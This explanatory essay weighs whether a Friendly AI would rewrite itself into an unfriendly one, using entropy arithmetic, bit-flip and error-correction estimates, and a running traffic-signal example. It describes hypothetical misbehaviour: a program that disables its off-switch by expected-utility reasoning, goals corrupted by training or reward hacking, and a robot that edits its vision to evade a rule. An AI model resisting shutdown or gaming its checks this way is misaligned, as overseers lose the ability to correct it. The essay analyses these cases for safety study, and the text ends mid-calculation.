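# Would a Friendly AI turn itself unfriendly? The broken-cup argument and the objections from self-modification

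## What Friendly AI meant, and six ways its goals could change

A Friendly AI is an artificial intelligence whose own goals lead it to act for the benefit of humans. The idea took shape around 2000, when a small group of futurists argued on mailing lists about how a machine with general intelligence would behave. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Eliezer Yudkowsky explained at nearly book length how one might design a Friendly AI. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published it. A short introduction to the same theory, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), had appeared a month earlier.

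Readers repeatedly objected that an AI that can rewrite its own code will sooner or later rewrite itself into something dangerous. One reply is that an AI has no natural drift in that direction, so expecting it to turn unfriendly by itself is like expecting a broken cup to reassemble. The strength of this reply depends on the kind of AI and on what "by itself" means.

### The seed AI

Yudkowsky had in mind a "seed AI", a term he coined. In *Re: AI*, a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (1999) defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of its hardware or can develop nanotechnology. Another member of the list had just dismissed talk of such a machine being humanity's nemesis, and Yudkowsky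 replied that he was not worrying about that either. By June 2001 he was writing that the future of humanity was at stake.

Yudkowsky compared the designers of such a machine to the engineers of a toll bridge, who should plan for ten times the expected traffic, most of it in fifteen-ton trucks. The designers should likewise assume that the AI will change its own architecture quickly and without human help, that it may far surpass human ability in weeks or hours, and that its Friendliness has to survive all of those changes.

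### Goals, subgoals and utility

Suppose a program runs a city's traffic lights to minimise accidents, an example close to one of Yudkowsky's own. Its goal system is the set of parts that represent what it is trying to bring about and use that representation to choose actions. Minimising accidents is its final goal, which it pursues for its own sake (a "supergoal" in the 2001 texts). A subgoal is something it pursues only because it predicts that doing so will serve a final goal. For example, the program may try to keep the ring road flowing because stop-and-go traffic causes collisions. It may then seek a good rush-hour forecast and enough memory to compute it.

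Subgoals change as the world changes. If the city closes the ring road, the program drops its subgoals for that road but keeps its final goal of preventing accidents. A change in behaviour is therefore poor evidence of a change in final goals. Yudkowsky imagines a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents, but they disagree about which side is safer. A traffic program that switched sides after seeing the accident figures would still have the same final goal.

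Yudkowsky gives a worked example of how a step towards a goal gets its value from the goal. An event is worth 23.75 if it happens and 8.94 if it does not, so bringing it about gains 14.81. A step with an 83 per cent chance of bringing it about is worth 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. If the gain later drops to 10.06, the value of the step drops to 8.35 without the AI having to decide separately to care less about it.

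A utility function states the final goal itself in numbers: it is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. For the traffic program the simplest choice is minus the number of accidents in a year. To compare two signal plans, the program multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability under the plan, and adds up the results:

EU(plan) = Σ P(outcome | plan) × U(outcome)

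A plan with an even chance of 100 or 140 accidents scores −120, so it beats a plan that is certain to lead to 130.

Self-modification means that an agent changes its own code, its weights (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) or its decision rule, or builds a successor to replace it. Many of these changes can leave the goal intact. The traffic program could rewrite its forecasting routine to run twice as fast and keep the same goal. Rewriting the routine that counts accidents is riskier, because that routine helps define the goal.

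### Why the designers rejected outside constraints

In fiction, the standard picture of a safe AI was a machine with a dangerous nature restrained by orders, most famously Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The Friendly AI project rejected this picture and intended friendliness to be what the AI itself wanted. *What is Friendly AI?* compares trying to protect a goal system from its owner to charging at a supposedly locked door and finding it ajar. An AI's designers decide what its nature will be, whereas a human being comes with a nature that others have to deal with.

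On this view, a lock on the goal system adds no protection. In Yudkowsky's words, if the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, "you've already lost". Suppose the engineers give the traffic program a separate module that vetoes any change to the goal of fewer accidents. As long as the program wants fewer accidents, it has no reason to change that goal, so the module has nothing to veto. Once the program wants something else, the module is an obstacle, but the program can rewrite the module's code.

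Yudkowsky also argued that a maturing AI would correct odd pieces of its own code. If a programmer inserts a routine that makes the AI believe the sky is green, whatever its cameras record, a young AI will accept the belief. An older one, able to reason about where its beliefs come from, will notice the anomaly and correct it. Yudkowsky expected the AI to remove a bolted-on prohibition in the same way. The programmers would then have to protect the prohibition with an inhibition, and the inhibition with another, until they were fighting every improvement in the AI's intelligence. He called this the Adversarial Swamp. Features that the AI has its own reasons to want are far more durable. If someone replaces its fast sorting algorithm with a slow one, the AI will restore the fast one as soon as it notices.

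All this depends heavily on the assumption that the AI can read and tidy its own goal system. It also leaves room for safeguards, provided the AI agrees to them. Yudkowsky thought it should agree, since stray radiation or a programming error could turn it into something its present self would regard as unfriendly. In another mailing-list exchange, *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?*, he answered a question about such a machine programming itself. He said that an AI not clever enough to avoid mistakes should at least be clever enough to know this and to help its programmers guard against them.

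The designers also wanted a Friendly AI's goals to be able to change in some respects. The danger lay in changes that would lead it away from human benefit. *What is Friendly AI?* describes an AI in a car factory whose absolute final goal is to paint cars green. When the factory switches to red, the AI resists having its goal changed, because it predicts that its future self would then paint the cars red. The proposed remedy was for the AI to treat its stated goals as a best estimate, which its programmers can correct as they might correct its beliefs about the colour of the sky.

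### Hostile and indifferent AI

An unfriendly AI is any AI whose goals lead to serious harm to humans. It may be hostile, meaning that the harm is one of its goals, or indifferent, meaning that it causes the harm while pursuing something else. Early writing did not always distinguish "unfriendly" from "hostile". *What is Friendly AI?* uses "hostile" and "unFriendly" interchangeably for the machines in *The Matrix* and *Terminator*.

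Yudkowsky's traffic example shows the indifferent kind. He describes a controller that treats congestion as bad in itself, with no notion of why people want to get anywhere. It might start running over pedestrians to speed up the cars, without any hostility toward them, because its goals don't treat running people over as bad. A program that counts only accidents could cause harm less directly, by holding every light in the city at red. If drivers obeyed, collisions would become rare, but no ambulance would reach a hospital.

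To be hostile, a program must represent people and rank outcomes higher because people suffer in them. Indifference can result from a simple omission, such as a list of road users that leaves out cyclists. Showing that a traffic program is very unlikely to develop hatred therefore doesn't show that it is unlikely to drop cyclists from its list.

An AI can also be unfriendly from the start because its designers gave it the wrong goal, which is a design failure rather than a change of goals. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) separates this problem from that of keeping a well-specified "abstract invariant", a fixed target, in place while the goal system modifies itself. Yudkowsky considered keeping the target in place relatively straightforward in theory, and wrote that the hard part was finding a kind of target that would not wipe out the human species. The fear that a Friendly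 AI will turn itself unfriendly is about whether the target stays in place.

### What "spontaneously" can mean

People who feared that a Friendly AI would spontaneously turn against humans feared different events. *Creating Friendly AI* ends with answers to questions that Yudkowsky had often met on mailing lists. Some people asked whether AIs would decide to serve their own goals instead of humanity's, a worry about a motive that appears without a source. Others asked how anyone could keep a self-modifying AI from modifying its goal system, a worry that the AI would choose to change its goals. Yudkowsky thought the question he heard most often was what would happen if the subgoals overthrew the supergoals, a worry that a means would become an end.

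Later writing uses "spontaneously" no more precisely. Richard Loosemore, a critic of AI doomsday scenarios, argues that certain badly designed AIs would detect a contradiction in their own design and "spontaneously self-modify to make" themselves safe. Here the AI acts on purpose, and "spontaneously" means only that nobody told it to. A memory cell that flips when radiation strikes it also changes without orders, but by accident. Evidence about one of these events is little help in judging the other, so it is useful to sort the possibilities, of which there are at least six, by what causes the change.

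1. Random corruption of the stored goal. A hardware fault or a stray particle alters the place where the AI keeps its goal. If the fault flips the minus sign in the traffic program's utility function, the program will start to maximise accidents.

2. A new motive from nowhere. The AI acquires a final goal that nobody gave it and that no identifiable step in its history explains. The traffic program comes to resent its operators, say, or to value its own survival for its own sake.

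3. Deliberate choice. The AI's goal system is in working order and the AI understands it. It considers replacing its final goal, predicts what will follow, and goes ahead.

4. A mistake during self-modification. The AI means to keep its goal but builds a successor that does not quite share it. The traffic program might write a faster accident counter that misses collisions with bicycles. A run of such errors would produce value drift, a gradual change in final goals that neither the agent nor its designers intended; *What I Think, If Not Why*, a later essay, describes an AI that improves itself haphazardly and picks up drift of this sort on the way.

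5. Reinterpretation as the AI learns. The wording of the goal stays the same while the AI's picture of the world changes underneath it. Suppose the traffic program understands an accident as a collision that nobody could have foreseen. Once it can forecast every collision, nothing counts as an accident any more. Philosophers and AI researchers call this an ontological crisis: the agent's improved picture of the world no longer contains the concepts in which its goal is stated.

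6. Change produced by training. People, or an automatic procedure that they set up, adjust the AI in response to its behaviour, and the adjustment gives it a goal that they did not intend. Engineers who reward the traffic program for low accident reports may end up with a program that prefers unreported accidents. Yudkowsky's example from 2004 is an AI that learns from the task of making humans smile and becomes content to fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

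The same failure can sometimes have more than one cause. In wireheading, for example, an agent alters its own reward signal or measure of success instead of achieving the goal that the signal was meant to track. The traffic program could set its accident counter to zero by choice, through a careless edit, or because training had produced that behavior. Yudkowsky notes a similar case in Eurisko, a program written by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat in the early 1980s that could modify its own rules. One piece of the program assigned desirability to itself.

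### Language models and the 2001 picture

The seed AI's designers would write down its goals, but developers of today's large language models write a training procedure instead. The procedure adjusts billions of weights until the model predicts text well, and further training then favours some kinds of answer over others. Whatever goals the model has are spread through those weights and are not stated in any line of code. In 2001 Yudkowsky listed "self-opaque neural nets", networks that cannot inspect their own workings, among the comfortable assumptions that a careful designer should not rely on, because such an AI would lack the skill to rewrite its goals or resist correction. His list of harder assumptions included an AI whose thinking humans cannot read. Language models partly fit both descriptions. A model cannot look up its final goal in its own weights, and its developers have to infer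 that goal from the model's behaviour and from partial measurements of its internal activity.

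## The broken cup comparison and the physics behind it

The comparison between a Friendly AI and a broken cup compresses an argument with three premises:

1. To turn unfriendly, a Friendly AI would have to undergo a specific and highly organised change.

2. Undirected processes almost never produce specific and highly organised changes.

3. Nothing in the design of a Friendly AI directs such a change.

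If all three hold, a Friendly AI will almost certainly not turn unfriendly by itself. The cup illustrates the second premise. No law of motion prevents the shards of a broken cup from jumping back together, yet nobody expects it to happen. The shards correspond to the Friendly AI and the whole cup to the unfriendly one, which makes sense if hostility is a mechanism with many parts that have to fit together. To hate people and act on it, a program needs a representation of persons, a preference for outcomes that hurt them and a way of turning this preference into plans.

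In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky made much the same point with a different comparison. He argued that complex machinery of the kind evolution builds does not appear spontaneously in source code, just as pizzas do not start growing on palm trees. The cup comparison has the advantage that one can calculate the odds.

The third premise needs a separate defence. The essay *Ghosts in the Machine* answers the objection that an AI able to modify its own source code will remove any constraints by asking where that decision would come from. Whatever a program decides results from a chain of causes that began with its original code, so a decision to drop Friendliness would need a cause somewhere in that chain.

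This rules out a motive that arises without a cause, but not one whose cause the programmers overlooked. A bug, a sensor reading or a misunderstood instruction can lead the code to produce a result that nobody intended, without breaking any physical law. The third premise has to mean that nothing in the design pushes towards unfriendliness, whether or not anyone put it there on purpose. Somebody would have to establish that for each program, and facts about cups don't help.

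### Why a broken cup stays broken

If you shake a tray of a hundred coins, it will almost always show a mixture of heads and tails. This happens because far more arrangements are mixed, not because any force works against the all-heads arrangement. Only one arrangement has every coin showing heads, while about 10^29 have exactly fifty heads.

A cup contains roughly 10^25 atoms, and the floor and the air hold many more. Vastly more arrangements of all these atoms look like "shards on a very slightly warmer floor" than like "whole cup on a table". The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann connected such counts to entropy, a quantity that engineers already knew how to measure from heat and temperature:

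S = k ln W

Here S is the entropy, W is the number of microscopic arrangements that look the same from the outside, ln is the natural logarithm, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. Because of the logarithm, a difference in entropy corresponds to a ratio between two counts:

W(whole) / W(broken) = exp(−ΔS / k)

If every microscopic arrangement is equally likely, this ratio also gives the rough odds of finding the cup whole again.

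Suppose the cup weighs 0.3 kg and falls 0.75 m. It loses 0.3 × 9.81 × 0.75, or about 2.21 joules, of potential energy. A little of this energy creates the shards' new surfaces, and nearly all the rest becomes heat in the shards, the floor and the air. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the entropy rises by 2.21 / 300, or about 0.0074 joules per kelvin. Dividing by Boltzmann's constant, k, gives roughly 5 × 10^20, so the odds of a reversal are on the order of exp(−5 × 10^20).

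For the cup to return to the table, the molecules of the floor, which normally jostle in all directions, would have to push upwards together, give back the 2.21 joules, drive every shard into its place and throw the cup three-quarters of a metre into the air. The chance of this is one in N, where N has about 200 billion billion digits. Waiting would barely improve the odds. If the atoms had changed arrangement 10 trillion times a second since the Big Bang, they would have gone through about 4 × 10^30 arrangements, which would shorten N by only about thirty digits.

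The calculation applies only to undirected motion. A person with glue can mend a cup, and a potter can make a new one from clay. Neither breaks any law of physics, because both increase the entropy of their surroundings by more than they reduce it in the cup. The argument therefore depends on its third premise as much as on its second, although the second gets all the attention.

The enormous exponent does not carry over to the AI, because nearly all of it comes from the heat. Suppose the cup broke into twenty shards, each of which could lie on the floor in any of 10^12 distinguishable positions. The shards then have 10^240 possible arrangements, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 553, compared with 5 × 10^20 for the heat. A goal in a computer's memory resembles the pattern of the shards, because it is an arrangement of a modest number of symbols and has nothing corresponding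 to the dispersed heat. Only the method carries over, which is to count the arrangements of each kind and see which kind is rare.

### When the comparison reverses

If an AI stores its final goal as a string of 300 bits, there are 2^300 possible strings, or about 2 × 10^90. If one of them encodes a particular hostile goal, such as waging a war of extermination like the machines in the films, a string chosen at random matches it with probability 2^−300, or about 5 × 10^−91.

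Corruption of a stored goal, however, starts from the intended string and changes a few bits, so it isn't a random choice among all strings. Suppose each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping on a given day. The hostile string will typically differ from the intended one in about 150 of its 300 bits. All of those bits would have to flip while the other 150 stayed the same, which has a probability of about 10^−900 on any one day. If "unfriendly" means one specific hostile mind, the cup comparison is sound and, if anything, understates how unlikely the change is.

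But "unfriendly" also covers indifferent AIs, so it describes far more than one string. Muehlhauser and Bostrom argue in *Why We Need Friendly AI* that a superintelligent machine with almost any final goal, even solving a mathematics problem, would want to take the resources that people depend on. If they are right, unfriendly strings are common and Friendly ones are rare and ordered. The Friendly AI then corresponds to the whole cup, which can break without any organised process, for example when an elbow knocks it.

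If "unfriendly" means any departure from the intended goal, a single flipped bit among the same 300 may be enough. With one chance in a million for each bit, the probability that at least one flips on a given day is about 3 in 10,000, or roughly once every nine years. Changing only the definition, with the same hardware, string and fault, raises the probability from 10^−900 to 3 × 10^−4.

One of Yudkowsky's arguments against spontaneous selfishness is that a malfunction that made an AI value itself should be no more likely to carry through than one that made it value an arbitrary quark. He allowed that malfunctions may more often make an AI value something inside itself, such as its own indicator of success. The argument is a fair answer to people who expect a selfish machine, but it is less reassuring to anyone who fears indifference, since a powerful AI devoted to a quark would have no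 more reason to spare people than a selfish one.

How far the comparison reverses depends on the AI's abilities. Muehlhauser and Bostrom are writing about a superintelligence, which could take the resources it needed. A traffic program of ordinary ability with a garbled goal would jam a city's traffic until an engineer switched it off. The AI also has to keep working after the damage. If its goal is scrambled and it can no longer form a plan, it has stopped being Friendly but poses almost no danger.

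Yudkowsky roughly estimated that an AI would suffer several dozen unrecoverable crashes, from causes such as memory failures and random damage, before the first mistake that destroyed its Friendliness. He then expected several dozen obvious failures of Friendliness before one that the programmers missed. If "several dozen" means 36 and the faults arrive in random order, one serious fault in 37 destroys Friendliness and one in 37 of those goes unnoticed. The first serious fault therefore has about one chance in 1,369 of destroying Friendliness without the programmers noticing. These proportions are Yudkowsky's guesses, but if they are roughly right, the programmers would probably get plenty of warning. This is a respectable engineering argument, but the risk it describes is an ordinary one, far more likely than a broken cup reassembling itself.

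The first premise can also fail on the narrow reading, in which "unfriendly" means "hostile". Most hostile strings may lie 150 flips away from the intended goal, but some could be much closer. A single bit may hold the minus sign that separates seeking an outcome from avoiding it. An AI with a detailed and accurate picture of human welfare already has nearly everything that hostility requires, and if this bit flips, it will start to work against that welfare. The probability of this is one in a million per day, as for any other bit, so the first premise is false for this design. A sensible designer would avoid the problem by choosing an encoding in which no workable goal lies within a few flips of another.

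When reversed, the comparison also bears on Loosemore's prediction that certain unsafe AIs would make themselves safe. On the broad reading of "unfriendly", this is like shards forming a cup. But Loosemore's AI would make the change on purpose, much as a person mends a broken cup. Whether a given AI would react this way depends on its design, and counting strings cannot settle the question.

### Copies, votes and repair

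A good reply to the reversal is that people can copy a stored goal exactly, compare the copies and correct any changes, which they can't do with the atoms of a cup.

The simplest scheme keeps three copies of the goal and reads each bit by majority vote. Let p be the probability that a given bit is wrong in one copy, and suppose that errors in different copies are independent. The vote goes wrong only if at least two of the three copies are wrong in the same place. There are three ways to choose a pair of wrong copies, each with probability p²(1 − p), and all three are wrong with probability p³. The total is

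3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

which for small p is about 3p². With p at one in a million, the error rate per bit falls to 3 in a million million. For the whole 300-bit goal, the chance of a wrong reading on a given day drops from 3 × 10^−4 to 9 × 10^−10.

Voting alone isn't enough, because errors pile up in the copies. If nobody corrects them, p creeps up towards one half, and at that point the majority is no more reliable than a single copy. The program therefore has to rewrite any outvoted bit with the winning value, and do so often. Over ten years, with the same fault rate as before, the difference is large:

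| Way of storing the 300-bit goal | Chance of a wrong goal after ten years |
|---|---|
| One copy | about 67 per cent |
| Three copies with a majority vote, never repaired | about 1.2 per cent |
| Three copies with a majority vote, repaired daily | about 1 in 300,000 |

Engineers have long used this kind of voting in spacecraft, where radiation flips bits much more often than on the ground. Its weak point is the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose that on one day in a billion, a power surge or a fault in the voting circuit corrupts all three copies together. That risk adds 10^−9 to a daily failure rate of 9 × 10^−10, more than doubling it, and adding a fourth and fifth copy would not reduce it. Once independent errors are rare enough, most of the remaining failures are ones that affect every copy at once.

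Another technique makes errors harmless by ensuring that they stop the machine from working. Yudkowsky mentions a guideline from nanotechnology, the proposed engineering of machines on the scale of molecules, that a self-replicating device should store its blueprint in encrypted form. Any copying error then turns the whole blueprint into random data, and the device doesn't work at all. Without encryption, a device with a slightly altered blueprint might still work and reproduce the alteration.

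The same method would work for a stored goal. If the encryption mixes all 300 bits, flipping one bit produces a string unrelated to the original, and the designer can ensure that almost no such string is a valid goal. The AI then halts instead of pursuing a slightly altered goal. A single flip also no longer turns seeking something into avoiding it.

Yudkowsky also described a "flight recorder" for finding faults after they occur. It stores every input to the AI and the exact clock tick at which the input arrived. The hardware must be fully deterministic, so that the same inputs always lead to the same internal states. Programmers can then replay the record to reconstruct the AI's exact state at any past moment. If an undisturbed replay ends in a different state from the real one, something disturbed the hardware during the original run.

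Verifying an AI's entire history this way takes as much computation as the AI has used since it was first switched on, so a project three years old might need another three years. Yudkowsky thought that a recorder would reduce anxiety much more than risk, by showing that not even one bit flipped by radiation had altered the AI's course. He recommended a recorder only for projects with a lot of money, and frequent snapshots for all others.

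He expected the AI to do much of the repair itself, restoring a deleted function as readily as it would fix a slowed-down sorting algorithm. In his words, "Perturb the design, and the design will swiftly return to the norm." A cup can't repair itself, because it contains no description of a cup and nothing that could act on one. On this view, a Friendly AI is harder to break than a cup, whichever meaning of "unfriendly" is used.

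Yudkowsky himself pointed out that, strictly speaking, the argument covers subgoals and not final goals. The AI restores a missing function because its final goal gives it a reason to, but if the fault is in the final goal, the AI judges every proposed repair by the altered goal. Suppose a fault in the traffic program's memory changes "fewest accidents" to "fewest journeys". This changes the "norm" to which the design returns, so the program compares its code with the new goal, finds that the two agree, and repairs nothing. Treating the stated goal as a best estimate would help, but a fault could damage that part of the design too. Automatic voting avoids this problem as long as it corrects the bits before the AI acts on them, because the circuit that counts the votes doesn't rely on any goal.

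### The text of a goal and its meaning

All these methods preserve a string of symbols, but an AI's behaviour also depends on the routines that interpret the string, the concepts those routines use and the planner that acts on the result. For example, the traffic program could hold three identical copies of the instruction to minimise accidents while its accident counter has stopped registering collisions with bicycles. The program would then neglect cyclists even though every vote among the copies was unanimous.

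The counter and the planner can be protected from random faults in the same way, by storing three copies of the whole program instead of three copies of a line. But a self-modifying AI is supposed to change its own code, and comparing copies bit by bit cannot distinguish an improvement from an error. Error correction needs a fixed original to return to, which self-modification replaces. If the system treats every difference as a fault, it will undo every improvement. If it lets the AI approve a new version and then writes that version to all three copies, it will protect any mistakes in the new version along with the rest.

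Error correction also preserves a bad goal as well as it preserves a good one. Developers of language models can store and copy a model's weights exactly, so random decay is a minor concern for them. If training has given the model a goal they did not want, every copy will have it.

The cup comparison is therefore most useful for random corruption of an AI's goals, but even there it is not enough. Random corruption is unlikely to produce one particular hostile goal, provided that no such goal is only a bit flip or two away from the intended one. Far more goals are merely wrong, and improbability doesn't protect the AI against those. Its safety then depends on copying and repair, which engineers understand very well.

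The comparison also applies to part of the worry about new motives. If a motive such as resentment could arise only by chance from unrelated pieces of code, the counting argument holds and the odds are negligible. The argument fails if the motive could develop from something already in the program, because the process would then not be random.

In the remaining cases, the changes are directed. An AI that considers replacing its goal compares the consequences, and one that learns adjusts its concepts to fit the evidence. Training pushes a network's weights towards whatever earns a reward. None of these processes picks an arrangement at random from all the possible ones, so we can infer very little about their outcomes from the number of arrangements.

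Self-modification is a mixed case because the errors may be accidental, but the AI deliberately chooses which changes to keep. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, the haphazard changes that may cause value drift are also net improvements. Yudkowsky expected crashes to serve as a warning, but they would be of limited use here. An AI that tests its successors will discard versions that crash and keep those that work well, and a version with an altered goal may work very well.

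## Whether unfriendly motives can appear in a program that never had them

Even if resentment almost never arises by chance, it might grow out of something a program already has, such as its ability to predict what people will do. Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that it would not, because resentment, selfishness and the love of power are complex functional adaptations. Biologists use this term for traits with many cooperating parts, like the eye, that natural selection built because they helped their owners reproduce. People easily miss the parts of a motive because every mind they have dealt with contains them, so they expect the same motives in a machine, a mistake known as anthropomorphism.

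### What it takes to hit back

Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine punching an AI in the nose. A human who is punched clenches their fists and feels a rush of adrenaline before having time to think. A young AI has no such built-in reactions. It might note that a fist had hit its nose and decide to stand somewhere else next time. If it knew a little more about people, it might ask the attacker whether the punch was necessary for some reason.

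To invent the idea of punching back, the AI would have to work out that the attacker meant to cause damage and that the two of them are now opponents, as in chess, where whatever one side wants is bad for the other. Even then, it would have no reason to strike until it learned that humans attack less often when they expect retaliation.

In the traffic version of the story, a man who hates machines removes a gigabyte of the program's memory. The program registers that this conflicts with its subgoal of having at least 512 gigabytes. It has no reason to guess that the man hates the program rather than its memory chips or the city's traffic.

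Yudkowsky conceded that a real seed AI would have read about revenge many times on the internet. But it could know about retaliation without feeling any urge to retaliate. It would treat retaliation as a possible subgoal and choose it only when doing so served its final goal.

His opponents usually replied that an instinct is faster, so the AI would give itself one. Yudkowsky answered that this speed advantage matters much more in brains than in computers. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, which leaves a person in a fight time for only a few steps of thought, so evolution had to prepare the response in advance. A processor that ticks two billion times a second can work out the response each time. He estimated that an instinct would make the AI between 0.01 and 1 per cent faster. Judged by the AI's present goal, that gain would not justify the instinct, because the AI would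 sometimes strike when doing so worked against that goal.

The estimate assumes that the AI has already done the hard thinking and only has to retrace it. In an unfamiliar situation, predicting whether a blow will benefit humanity could take far longer than throwing it. A program short of time would then have some reason to store a rough rule and follow it without checking.

### Where selfishness comes from

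Human goals tend to contain the word "I", which refers to a different person for each speaker. If John tells Sally that his philosophy is to look out for John, she will hear advice to look out for Sally. Yudkowsky traced this to natural selection, which works mainly on individuals and so produced goals centred on the individual. He thought selfishness was something added to a mind, not what remains when kindness is removed. He argued that if selfishness came simply from a mind's ability to think about itself, a goal system would value itself, but humans value the whole human, which is the unit that reproduces.

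He explained rebellion in the same way. For millions of years, tribal politics helped decide who got food and mates, so our ancestors evolved to resent low status and to try to replace the chief. A traffic program has no such ancestors, and the pizza on the palm tree illustrates why that matters. A palm can grow a coconut, which is also complicated, because its genes contain the instructions, but nothing in its history equips it to make dough and cheese.

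When people asked whether AIs would decide to serve their own goals instead of humanity's, Yudkowsky replied, "What goals? Where would these goals come from?" This question is more useful than the pizza example because some programs could have a source for such goals. For instance, a developer might breed AIs by copying the most successful ones with small changes. Yudkowsky doubted that this would produce human vices without human conditions. He thought self-serving beliefs would evolve only if the AIs competed, lied, and gave away their real beliefs through some outward sign, like a facial expression.

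But he also considered breeding in which the goals could mutate. He thought the likely result was an AI whose final goal was to solve whatever problem its breeders had set. Such an AI would not be selfish, but it would no longer be Friendly. Language models might acquire unfriendly motives another way, since they learn from text by people who have all of these motives.

### Removing the human tampering

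Blake, Stahl and Fairweather, in *Robot Ethics*, raise this objection against Yudkowsky's design by name. They argue that an AI that can change its own programming might pursue some of its goals by changing others. If the AI is truly alien, they say, the goal "feel sympathetic towards humanity" will conflict with its nature and will probably be among the first it drops.

Yudkowsky's essay *Ghosts in the Machine* argues against the idea that an AI has a nature apart from its program. He says people imagine a programmer giving instructions to a little ghost, which decides whether it likes them. One of his examples is a beginner whose program printed a total before calculating it. The student thought the computer should put the lines in the right order because that order was obvious, but nothing in the machine could recognize it. In the same way, an AI cannot find its goals irksome unless some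 part of its code computes that they are. The designer of a Friendly AI builds the whole machine as a conscience, rather than adding a conscience to a selfish machine.

Programs can still surprise the people who write them. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, found better moves than its programmers could have, although every move followed from their code. A reader of the essay described an unwanted surprise from a robot that has a task to finish and a rule against pushing hard when it sees a human. Its planner finds that the robot can finish sooner by adjusting its vision software so that it doesn't see the human. However, this robot has a goal and a restriction that works against it, the arrangement Yudkowsky wanted designers to avoid.

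In *14 objections against AI/Friendly AI/The Singularity answered* (2007), the Finnish writer Kaj Sotala took up the same worry, that a superintelligence could rewrite itself to remove "human tampering". He answered that being able to do something is not a reason to do it, since he could drive a knife through his own heart and does not. A mind would therefore need a separate reason to remove a desire. A mother did not choose to love her children, but she doesn't want to lose that love merely because she was born with it. Sotala added that humans may resent control because our ancestors had fewer children when others controlled them, and that a designed mind need not share this resentment.

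People sometimes have a reason to give up one desire for the sake of another. A smoker may want to lose the craving for cigarettes because he also wants to live. Sotala's answer is therefore convincing for an AI with a single final goal, but less so for one with several. If a designer gives an AI one goal of helping people and another of winning at chess, the AI may have a reason to weaken the first for the sake of the second. Blake and colleagues are right that one goal can threaten another, though wrong to assume that every AI has a latent alien nature. Yudkowsky's design avoids this conflict by making Friendliness the only final goal.

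Their own proposal is to build a social robot with a nature like ours and treat it as an equal. Yudkowsky had already considered a similar idea, and pointed out that almost any agent has reason to stay on good terms with its rough equals, even one that only wants to build a 200-foot cheesecake. That reason disappears when the agent becomes so powerful that people can no longer help or hurt it. Its builders would have to give it a loyalty that lasts beyond this point, and he saw no reason to think this would be easier than building unconditional Friendliness.

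### When a means becomes an end

Yudkowsky used the phrase "subgoal stomp" for the worry that a subgoal might displace the final goal it was meant to serve. The usual example was curiosity. A Friendly AI should be curious because discoveries help it to help people, but it might come to find curiosity more interesting than Friendliness.

Yudkowsky thought this made sense for a human but almost no sense for an AI. If "interesting" means a feeling of pleasure that strengthens some thoughts at the expense of others, his AI has no such feeling. If it means "desirable", the AI would need a second measure of desirability, and someone has to explain how that measure got into the code and took control.

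His positive argument was that a subgoal has no worth of its own. In what he called a cleanly causal goal system, final goals, beliefs and decisions are enough to describe everything. The AI values curiosity only in the sense that it believes curiosity will lead to human benefit. If it stops believing this, no separate desire for curiosity remains to oppose the final goal. Letting a subgoal defeat the final goal would be like finishing a tower of blocks by pulling out the bottom block and putting it on top.

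The traffic program, for example, normally has reason to experiment, because experiments usually improve its forecasts and better forecasts usually prevent accidents. But if one experiment would improve the forecasts enough to prevent five accidents while causing eight itself, its value is 5 − 8, or −3, however much the program would learn from it. A subgoal gets value from the final goal only in cases where the prediction that it serves that goal holds.

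The reply assumes that the AI's final goal is separate from everything the AI learns to do on the way to it, that the AI updates the worth of its subgoals when its predictions change, and that it looks far enough ahead to see the damage. Yudkowsky discussed several ways this could go wrong. In his best-known case, someone asks an AI to settle the Riemann Hypothesis, a mathematical problem that was then unsolved, and it turns the whole solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone. An AI that did this as a subgoal of helping people would have failed to look ahead. Yudkowsky thought that even a crude check, such as how many grams of matter a plan affects, would show that the AI needed to think harder before acting.

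Habits are another weak point. Yudkowsky imagined a programmer who asked an AI the time every evening for eight weeks, always between 6:22 and 6:53. When the programmer asked at 7:13 one evening, the AI answered "six-thirteen" out of a habit of starting with "six". Yudkowsky expected harmless slips like this, as well as crashes, to serve as a warning. But in a footnote he accepted that habits affecting decisions about changing the goal system itself could cause a catastrophe. His argument therefore shows that the AI would never knowingly let a subgoal defeat its final goal, but a malfunction could still cause this.

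We also learn little from it about language models. Yudkowsky said that positive feedback could wipe out whole systems of thought in a neural network, but should not be able to do so in his design. Today's language models are neural networks, and their developers train them with roughly this kind of feedback. Nobody has shown that such a model keeps its final goals separate from the habits that earned it rewards.

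### Harm without a new motive

These replies all concern new motives, but an AI can do great harm with the motives it started with. Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) argues that agents with very different final goals will have many of the same subgoals. Bostrom called this the instrumental convergence thesis. Whatever an agent wants, it is usually more likely to get it if it survives, keeps its present goals, becomes more intelligent, and has better technology and more resources.

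The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had called these subgoals drives, but Bostrom deliberately avoided the word. Most people file a tax return because not filing would get in the way of other things they want, and we wouldn't say they have a drive to file taxes. Similarly, an AI could resist being switched off because that would get in the way of its other goals.

A small calculation shows how. Suppose that the traffic program's only goal is to have few accidents. With the program in charge, the city will have 100 accidents next year. If the engineers switch it off and go back to fixed timers, there will be 130. The program puts the chance of this at 40 per cent if it does nothing, and at 10 per cent if it disables the remote switch. The expected numbers of accidents are:

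Leave the switch alone: 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 130 = 112

Disable the switch: 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 130 = 103

The program disables the switch, although it has no fear of death, no grudge against the engineers, and no term for survival in its utility function.

Now suppose that the engineers want to switch it off because it keeps so many lights red that ambulances arrive late. The program's goal leaves this out. If its designers had included the delays, and these did as much harm as 60 accidents, then keeping the program in charge would cost 160 instead of 100:

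Leave the switch alone: 0.6 × 160 + 0.4 × 130 = 148

Disable the switch: 0.9 × 160 + 0.1 × 130 = 157

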